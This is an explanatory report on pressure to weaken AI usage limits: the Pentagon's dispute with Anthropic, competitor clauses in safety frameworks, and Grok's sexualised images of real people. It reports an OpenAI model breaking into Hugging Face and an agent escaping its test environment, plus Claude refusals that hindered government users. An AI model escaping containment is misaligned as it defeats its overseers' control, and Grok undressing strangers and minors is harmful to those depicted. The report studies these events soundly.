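Investors and business customers helped to keep erotica out of ChatGPT. The US military, another large customer, pushed AI providers to drop limits that protect people who never use the product. Any large buyer can insist on fewer limits by refusing to sign a contract with restrictions and pointing to rivals who will sell without them. A government can also forbid its other suppliers to use a company's products in their work for it.

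### Earlier changes at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's usage policies explicitly banned military use until 10 January 2024, The Intercept (2024) reported. Google promised in 2018 not to work on weapons or some kinds of surveillance, and Data Center Dynamics quotes the promise. On 4 February 2025, Google replaced it with general principles, which SiliconANGLE (2025) describes.

| | Old wording | New wording |
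|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | No "weapons development" and no "military and warfare" | No use "to harm yourself or others", with developing or using weapons as an example |
| Google, February 2025 | No weapons meant "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and no surveillance "violating internationally acceptable norms" | "Appropriate human oversight" and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" |

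OpenAI said it wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply, according to The Decoder. It also told Verdict that it was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and that the old policy left unclear whether such work was allowed. Securing software is not what most people fear from military AI, so part of this change looks like the correction of an overly broad rule. But OpenAI removed the whole ban, when an exception for defensive work would have solved that problem. Its spokesman would not say whether the ban on harming others generally ruled out military use.

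Google came closer to openly citing competition. Two of its executives wrote of a "global competition" for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead (Fortune, 2025). The timing also fits political pressure, since Google's chief executive had attended Trump's inauguration weeks earlier (Fortune, 2025). Neither company cited a demand from the Pentagon, but both changes gave the Pentagon more suppliers to choose from when it fell out with Anthropic a year later.

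### Anthropic's two exceptions

Anthropic had loosened its rules for the military too. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for Pentagon work had fewer restrictions than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human in the loop.

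Both limits protect third parties, but they existed only in the contract, so Anthropic was relying on the military to follow them. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and it could not alter or shut down a copy once the military had it.

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic that to supply GenAI.mil, a military AI platform, it would have to drop every usage restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the Trump administration's name for the Secretary of Defense), extended the demand to the department's other AI suppliers by ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services. This requirement went well beyond the 2025 order on "woke AI", which dealt with slanted answers.

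Around the same time, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation abroad. Press reports linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, later wrote that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use. The court found no evidence of whether the executive was worried about ethics, legality or Claude's ability to do the job.

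### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

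The day before the deadline, Amodei (2026) refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred the military's suppliers from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. No US company had publicly received this designation before, according to CTV News.

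The formal notice, which Anthropic received on 4 March, was much narrower. Amodei (2026) explains in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the company read it as covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. That morning, Michael had sent Amodei new contract language with the comment "I think we are very close here".

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to

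On 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline, OpenAI reached an agreement to supply the Pentagon with models for classified work. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes the main clauses, including permission to use its models "for all lawful purposes".

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's contract |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans, even where the law allows it | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" |
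| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Other high-stakes decisions | No separate limit | None that require a human's approval under the same rules |
| Enforcement | The contract alone | The contract, cloud-only access, OpenAI's own filters and staff with security clearance |

The weapons clause in OpenAI's contract adds little to existing rules, because it requires human control only where those rules already do. The Pentagon can rewrite its own policy, but OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it. The clauses OpenAI published cite the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by date, but they do not exclude later versions.

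OpenAI's technical controls are an advantage over Anthropic's arrangement because they give OpenAI some means of detecting a violation. OpenAI also argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself, which its cloud-only contract does not allow. This argument is less convincing, since a weapon with a working data link might receive instructions from a model in a data centre.

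OpenAI and the Pentagon strengthened the surveillance clause after announcing the deal. On 2 March, they added that the ban covers tracking Americans with personal data bought from companies, and the Pentagon affirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. Customers may have influenced the change. The Claude app had risen to first place in Apple's App Store, ahead of ChatGPT, as users rallied behind Anthropic, and The Decoder says that OpenAI published the contract details because it felt the pressure.

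OpenAI said it did not know why Anthropic could not get the same deal. The reason may be that OpenAI defined its limits largely by reference to existing law, whereas Anthropic's exceptions applied regardless of what was legal. According to Fortune (2026), Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, had said that the military had no interest in mass surveillance, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If he meant it, the dispute was largely about who should set the limits.

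Google and xAI also had Pentagon contracts, and by late February both were supplying a new internal military network, Fortune reported. Hegseth's January order and his remark about other vendors suggest that both companies had accepted the "lawful use" wording or were about to. This evidence does not show when either company agreed to it for classified work, or whether the contracts kept any of the companies' own limits.

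### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The older one, Section 3252, concerns national security systems. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, sends disputes directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. That court decided *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) by a 2–1 vote.

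| | California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | The 2018 act |
| Definition of the risk | "An adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | "Any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic for public criticism | The government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
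| Notice to Anthropic | Unlawfully late | Soon enough, given the urgency |
| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld |

The two results are compatible. Bot Mutiny reports that the appeals court had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under the narrower definition, but held that they did not control its own case. On free speech, however, the judges looked at the same events and disagreed.

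The appeals majority, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), reasoned that the Pentagon gave Anthropic a large contract despite the company's long record of campaigning for AI safety, kept negotiating after Amodei published an essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons, and acted only when he refused the term. In California, Judge Lin emphasised that the two exceptions had stood for two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling them a security risk. Michael's memorandum justifying the designation said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

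Timing cannot settle this, because Amodei refused the term and criticised the Pentagon's position in the same public statement. The memorandum is better evidence of motive, and it partly supports both judges because it contains complaints about Anthropic's terms as well as its publicity.

The courts also described Anthropic's control over Claude differently. Judge Lin relied on undisputed evidence that Anthropic cannot access a deployed model, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new one before using it. The appeals majority replied that Anthropic shapes every new version through training, and that the military could not keep using old systems "trapped in amber". Both descriptions are accurate, because Anthropic cannot control a deployed copy, but the next version may refuse a task that the last one performed.

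The majority in the appeals ruling held that a supplier can be a risk without any bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It cited the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had sometimes stopped the model from doing what government users asked. In one case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Every large provider trains its models to refuse some requests, so this reasoning could apply to any of them. CCIA, a technology trade association, makes a similar point in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), which warns of greater uncertainty for contractors.

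Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage" and concluded that it requires deliberate deception, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argues that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

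On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would agree to rehear the case. Morse noted that the court had reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

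### What holding the limit cost

The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic could afford the direct loss. Its Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year, which is less than three days of the rent Anthropic later agreed to pay SpaceX for data centres.

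The threat to Anthropic's other business was far larger. The company told the California court that the government's measures, if they stood in full, could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" and eliminate 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

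Anthropic made these estimates and had a reason to make the harm look large. Most of that harm had no time to occur, because Judge Lin suspended the measures in her case on 26 March. The exclusion under the 2018 act stayed in force because the appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend it. That court described the harm as a "relatively contained risk" to one company.

The government also kept dealing with Anthropic. In April, the company announced Mythos, a model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity, and held talks with White House officials about working together on it. News reports cited in the California ruling said that the NSA and NASA had begun to deploy it. A supplier with a less capable model probably would not have got those meetings.

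The App Store ranking suggests some benefit to Anthropic, but it reflects a burst of interest, not how many people stayed or paid. Several Anthropic employees publicly praised Amodei's refusal, according to Common Dreams, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court. That goodwill may have helped Anthropic hire and keep staff, though signing a brief doesn't show that someone would change jobs.

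Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, with the Pentagon's exclusion still in force. The Associated Press reported that the offering was the largest on record, at about $81 billion, and that the first day's trading valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. The dispute did not ruin Anthropic, but the share price doesn't show that refusing the Pentagon's terms made the company more valuable. Investors were buying the whole company, whose models were already popular with businesses, especially for coding. Nobody knows what the shares would have sold for if Anthropic had accepted the terms in February. It might have kept its military business and lost few other customers.

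The refusal may also be more a result of the company's success than a cause of it. A company that earns most of its money elsewhere can afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer, while a smaller one that depended on military contracts might have had to give in.

### Who should set the limits

The government argues that a vendor should not decide how an elected government uses a lawful tool. Hegseth wrote that the country's armed forces answer to the president and the people, not to "unelected tech executives". According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. The Pentagon could need to make such a call in the middle of a battle.

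Thayer (2026) makes the case more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's position. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier keeping its software in critical military systems while reserving control over lawful uses, because commanders then can't be sure what the software will do.

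That is a good argument for choosing another supplier, and Anthropic did not dispute the Pentagon's right to do so. Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the military to a competitor. It is a weaker argument for barring Anthropic from other companies' military work, and it does not explain why the Pentagon threatened to force the company to stay. The uncertainty is also not unique to Claude. Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at the appeals hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other model of that kind.

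Amodei replies that surveillance law has not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, and until recently combining them would have taken a great many analysts. AI could automatically assemble them into a detailed picture of every American's life. "All lawful uses" would permit this until Congress acted. OpenAI and the Pentagon explicitly addressed purchased data in their March amendment, which suggests that the concern was reasonable.

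Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital to national defence, but said that current models were not reliable enough to control them. Unlike his other argument, this one doesn't depend on a gap in the law. A manufacturer usually knows more than its customer about how its product fails, so it has a good reason to refuse a particular use. That reason weakens as the models improve, or if the Pentagon's own tests show that they are reliable.

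Neither reply makes Anthropic a good permanent guardian of Americans' privacy. A company can change its policy at any time, and the people under surveillance can't vote its executives out. A law against buying such data without a warrant would protect them whichever company supplied the model. Until one passes, their protection depends on what each supplier can negotiate.

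## Safety commitments that depend on what rivals do

The Pentagon could press Anthropic to drop its limits partly because other vendors were willing to sell without them. Some AI companies also take rivals' conduct into account in their safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards those capabilities require. The frameworks cover catastrophes such as biological attacks, so they mostly protect third parties.

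### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms that could kill thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two thresholds for each danger. A model with "High" biological capability could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat, and OpenAI promises not to release such a model without safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A "Critical" model could, for example, help an expert develop a new and highly dangerous pathogen. OpenAI requires safeguards even while such a model is still in development.

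A short passage on "marginal risk" lets OpenAI adjust these requirements if it can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has developed or released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may do so only if it judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim. The adjustment must be in the same area of capability, so a rival's lack of comparable cyber safeguards would not justify weaker biological ones.

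OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision, which the board can reverse. A Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders makes recommendations, but the company's leadership appoints its members and can decide without it. The person who judges whether the conditions hold is therefore also responsible for keeping OpenAI ahead of the rival in question.

Rivals can also affect OpenAI's routine decisions. When the advisory group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including what other companies have released and how well they protect it. The conditions on marginal risk don't apply to this step, so a careless rival could make OpenAI's planned safeguards look sufficient without OpenAI announcing that it had lowered a requirement. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, though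 it may redact or summarise it.

OpenAI's public summary, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), shortens the clause to "we may adjust our requirements", followed by the conditions. Fortune (2025) reported that this line drew immediate criticism. Later that year, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) made a broader objection in the title of their paper, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. The framework's literal wording supports them, because it lets the chief executive accept any remaining risk and lists safeguards only as examples. Most voluntary policies have the same weakness, whether or not they include a clause about rivals.

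The law may limit how far OpenAI can use the clause. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote separately to meet Californian and European rules, has no equivalent passage. It covers smaller disasters, starting at about 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. OpenAI decides what is acceptable, but if it relaxed a safeguard because of a rival, it would still have to justify the result under this framework.

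### Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause

Anthropic used to make a stronger promise, which applied whatever other companies did. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that its earlier Responsible Scaling Policy matched levels of capability to the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable. Under the original wording, which PC Gamer quotes, Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind.

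Anthropic dropped the commitment on 24 February 2026, the same day that Hegseth gave Amodei the Pentagon's ultimatum. Anthropic (2026) presented the revision as a way to keep what had worked and improve the rest. The company told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

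Few companies have admitted as directly as Anthropic that competition weakened a safety commitment. Anthropic was worried about rivals building more capable models, not about them refusing fewer requests.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. If it goes ahead with a model despite high industry-wide risk, it may argue that its own models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. Anthropic calls this marginal risk analysis, and it serves much the same purpose as OpenAI's clause.

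| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Industry-wide risk is high, and Anthropic relies partly on the risk from other companies' models to justify going ahead |
| What can change | Required safeguards in that area of capability | Whether Anthropic proceeds without meeting its industry-wide recommendations |
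| Who decides | The chief executive or a designee, whom the board can overrule | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the argument plays a major role |
| What the company must disclose | The adjustment, and information showing that its safeguards are still stronger than the rival's | How rivals compare, how that affected the decision, the benefits of continuing, and its efforts to promote regulation |

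Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company, to oversee it. Requiring the trust's approval makes Anthropic's process harder to abuse than OpenAI's, where one executive can decide unless the board intervenes. Anthropic also promises to say publicly when it thinks a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total risk.

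Anthropic also lists situations in which its rivals' conduct would make it more careful. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has a clear lead in building one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If every competitor near that level has strong safeguards, Anthropic will match or exceed theirs, again delaying if necessary, but this commitment no longer applies if even one of those competitors lacks them. For other models, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match any rival's clearly better safeguard that it could adopt at similar cost, but it does not promise to delay.

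Google DeepMind's position is less specific. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The warning includes no threshold for how careless a rival would have to be, and no requirement that Google announce it was holding back from adopting the protocols. Google DeepMind's chief executive has also suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators, according to Semafor.

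It should be clear if OpenAI uses its clause, because the company has to acknowledge doing so. Anthropic is preparing for the danger that one developer pauses while less careful ones continue, which its July policy says "has not yet arisen".

### If a rival released a model with weak biological safeguards

Suppose a rival releases a model that can guide a biology student through making a known pathogen, and a simple jailbreak bypasses its refusals.

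OpenAI would first have to confirm that the rival's model reaches OpenAI's High threshold and has weaker safeguards than its own. It would then assess whether relaxing its own safeguards would add meaningfully to the overall risk. If the advisory group recommended a change and the chief executive agreed, OpenAI might, for example, stop blocking some laboratory questions. It would have to announce the change and show that its model was still better protected than the rival's. OpenAI could also leave its safeguards unchanged, because the clause does not require an adjustment.

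Anthropic would keep its existing biological safeguards, which it has committed in its policy to maintain or improve over time. This includes keeping filters at least as robust as the original ones and continually testing for jailbreaks. The rival's release would trigger Anthropic's commitments on highly capable models only if the rival's model could also automate AI research.

A rival's actions would matter more to Anthropic if Anthropic were building a model that could help a well-funded team create a new weapon capable of causing a pandemic. Anthropic recommends that the industry protect the weights of such models from much stronger attackers, but it doesn't promise to meet that standard alone. It could argue that a rival had already created most of the risk, and release its model without fully meeting the standard. If this argument played a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board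 and trust would have to approve the release.

Google could cite the rival as a reason not to adopt some of its protocols, but the 2025 wording gives no procedure for deciding.

Anthropic is therefore more firmly committed to a minimum level of protection against the kind of biological help that its current safeguards cover, while OpenAI has a more precise procedure for lowering such a minimum. But Anthropic's board can change the policy that sets this minimum after consulting the trust, and the company has already removed a commitment that many people thought was permanent.

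### Does one company's restraint protect anyone?

Defenders of these clauses argue, as people do about open-weight models, that refusing an attacker achieves nothing if someone else will help. A simple calculation shows what this argument assumes. Suppose 100 people a year seek dangerous help from a provider and its safeguards stop 95 of them. The provider relaxes the safeguards so that they stop only 50, and 45 more people get help. If all 45 would otherwise have got equally good help from a careless rival, the change adds nothing to the overall risk. If only 30 of them would have, then 15 more people now have dangerous help. In general:

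additional people helped = 45 × (1 − *s*)

where *s* is the share who would have got the same help elsewhere. OpenAI's condition on overall risk requires *s* to be very close to 1, since even a few additional attackers could be disastrous.

That is plausible for a determined, well-equipped group but less so for casual users, who may give up after a refusal. The defenders' argument is therefore weakest for the largest consumer products, including ChatGPT.

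Anthropic makes a different argument, about pausing development rather than refusing requests. If careful companies stop and others don't, it writes, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the best models. Critics of competitor clauses have almost the opposite worry, that companies which match a careless rival let that rival set the standard for everyone.

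Both concerns are reasonable, but they apply to different decisions. A company that pauses training may fall behind within months, while one that refuses to explain how to make a pathogen loses very few legitimate sales, especially if it can make exceptions for professionals. Competition is therefore a better reason to keep building models than to weaken their safeguards. Anthropic's policy largely reflects this distinction, whereas OpenAI's clause applies directly to safeguards.

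OpenAI's requirement that it stay more protective than the rival doesn't fully answer the critics. It prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but not from lowering its safeguards as that company lowers its own. If several developers adopted the same clause, each could keep its safeguards just above those of the least careful one, and each new release would raise the baseline risk against which the next company judged its own contribution. DeepSeek's release policy has a similar problem because its threshold also rises.

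Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now think every laboratory's safety promises are worthless. The second view goes too far, since a company can keep a promise for years before abandoning it. But even if Anthropic was right about its rivals, the revision gives competitors less reason to believe one another's promises. Anthropic's own commitment to match careful rivals only works if it can trust their account of their safeguards.

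### Stricter limits for the public, exceptions for professionals

OpenAI's cybersecurity requirements became stricter in 2026 as its models grew more capable. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons. An OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing, and there was early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

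OpenAI paused work on Astra. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, it also paused training for about two weeks on models it was preparing for release. New monitoring, which uses about 20% more computing power, examines every token (a word or part of a word) that its most capable models process and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do.

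On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without human guidance at each step. OpenAI said the designation required stronger safeguards.

This is evidence that the framework can require real sacrifices from OpenAI, even with its clause about rivals. But the company was also responding to an embarrassing failure of its own, and in August it announced that it was rewriting the framework because the old one no longer fitted its models. There was also a dispute about who was carrying out the framework. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI said the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

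RefusalBench showed that stricter safeguards also hinder legitimate users, including biologists. Gated access lets providers help these users without relaxing the limits for everyone else.

OpenAI's framework accepts "trust-based access" as a safeguard. If OpenAI can show that the people with access won't misuse a model, it doesn't have to show that the model would refuse them. Anthropic has used similar reasoning since October 2024. A model open to the public had to withstand intensive attempts to break its safeguards, but for sufficiently trusted users, Anthropic could rely on access controls and monitoring instead.

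OpenAI offers its two Daybreak tiers to approved security defenders. Anthropic offered Mythos for defensive cybersecurity, and its policy on biological and chemical weapons allows exemptions from its filters for trusted users. A vetted virologist can therefore get answers that the filters would block for the public. Third parties are still protected as long as the checks on users work, but a stolen account or a dishonest employee at an approved laboratory could get around those checks.

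OpenAI and Anthropic have reason to compete over these exceptions. A security company that fails one provider's check, or finds the approved version too cautious, can apply to the other. This competition would be less harmful than removing safeguards for everyone, since it would push providers to approve legitimate professionals quickly and refuse them less often. It could also push them to approve people too easily. The companies' frameworks don't show whether this is happening, but OpenAI's framework allows it to consider rivals' safeguards when judging its own, and those could include a rival's looser vetting.

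### Proposals for agreed limits

If companies loosen their safeguards because they expect rivals to be careless, an agreement binding all of them would remove that excuse. OpenAI and Anthropic moved towards one in late 2026, though they were mainly discussing how capable models should become rather than which requests models should answer.

On 23 November, Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported a proposal by Jakub Pachocki. He wanted laboratories to adopt common limits and not go beyond each one until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models. He suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. For a text of *N* tokens, where the model gave the *i*-th token a probability of *p*ᵢ, the measures are:

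loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives every correct token a one-in-eight chance has a loss of about 2.08 and a perplexity of 8. Better models have lower scores.

Pachocki also published OpenAI's own scores. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him acknowledging that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". The disclosure makes the proposal more credible, because OpenAI accepted this disadvantage before any rival had agreed to do the same.

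Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, endorsed the idea a week later. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they defended commercial competition as a source of progress and choice, but argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's argument that shared rules would keep careful laboratories from falling behind. The company said that in September, after an agent escaped its test environment, it had paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". The proposal did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

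Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but raised three objections to basing a limit on loss. One was that loss doesn't capture what a model learns from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which feedback teaches it to solve problems and write code. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his article, gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

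Kaplan also thought that a company could easily cheat by training a model in a way that worsened its loss without making it less capable. His last objection was that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. He also wanted to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

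These objections concern the measure rather than the principle. But a company could also delay an agreement by repeatedly asking for better measures, and the two companies had not agreed on a limit by early December. Unless an agreement also covered safeguards, each company could still decide what its models help people do. The agreement would also have to include the Chinese developers of open-weight models, or companies could still point to a careless rival.

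Antitrust law is another obstacle, because it restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, the Associated Press reported. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

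Public statements in favour of slowing down are weak evidence of an agreement, but a joint document with numerical limits would be much stronger evidence. Pachocki's plan may reduce the risk of being treated as an agreement because, as Kaplan describes it, each laboratory would adopt the limits individually. Anthropic's existing promise to match careful rivals doesn't require a deal either, but it does require strong evidence of what those rivals are doing, which is harder to get if their lawyers advise them not to talk.

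Legislation would avoid much of this difficulty, since companies that follow the same law don't need an agreement with each other. In its policy, Anthropic says the best way to apply its recommendations would probably be through outside bodies with authority over all the relevant developers. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews Amodei's latest essay, which proposes laws that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and would place outside evaluators inside AI companies with access similar to employees'. Altman has also backed independent auditors and shared standards, according to *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* (Kanchwala).

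## How law and public pressure restored limits on Grok

Legislation can bind every provider at once, but it rarely passes before harm occurs. In December 2025, xAI let everyone on X use Grok to edit photographs of other people, and until 9 January it did little to stop users from digitally undressing strangers. Governments then pressed the company to adopt limits that its main rivals already had.

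### How the images spread

A user who saw a photograph on X could reply "@Grok put her in a bikini", and Grok would publicly post the altered picture in the same thread. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a study for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, examined 20,000 of Grok's images from 25 December to 1 January. Just over half showed people in underwear, bikinis or similarly little clothing, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. Only 6% of the images showed recognisable public figures, so most of the people depicted were probably ordinary users. In one thread, a teenager asked Grok for a picture of herself as a ballerina, and Grok then complied when strangers asked for a bikini and a sexual pose.

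xAI's written rules already forbade some of this. Its acceptable use policy banned the sexualisation of children, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026). But users didn't need a jailbreak, because Grok followed plain requests, as AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) explains. xAI had a floor in its usage policy that its training and filters did not enforce.

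Grok's account posted an apology on 28 December for sexualised images of two young girls. Three days later, Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini, which sharply increased use of Grok. On 3 January he warned that people who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it, putting the responsibility on users. Conger and colleagues reported that on 6 January, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history without mentioning the images.

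On X, Grok produced sexualized images at a much higher rate than existing websites for undressing people in photographs. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour from Grok's account over one day. The five other leading sites averaged 79 an hour, according to Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*.

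### How researchers arrived at 3 million

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, estimated that Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images on X in 11 days, from 29 December to 8 January. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok posted in that time. With the help of an AI tool, it classified 12,995 as sexualised, including 101 that appeared to show children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the results of scaling up those counts, which work out as follows:

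12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million

101 ÷ 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 23,300

Each sampled image therefore represents about 231 on X. Sampling error could plausibly shift the larger estimate by only about 30,000 in either direction. The estimate for children is less certain because it is based on a count of only 101, which gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone.

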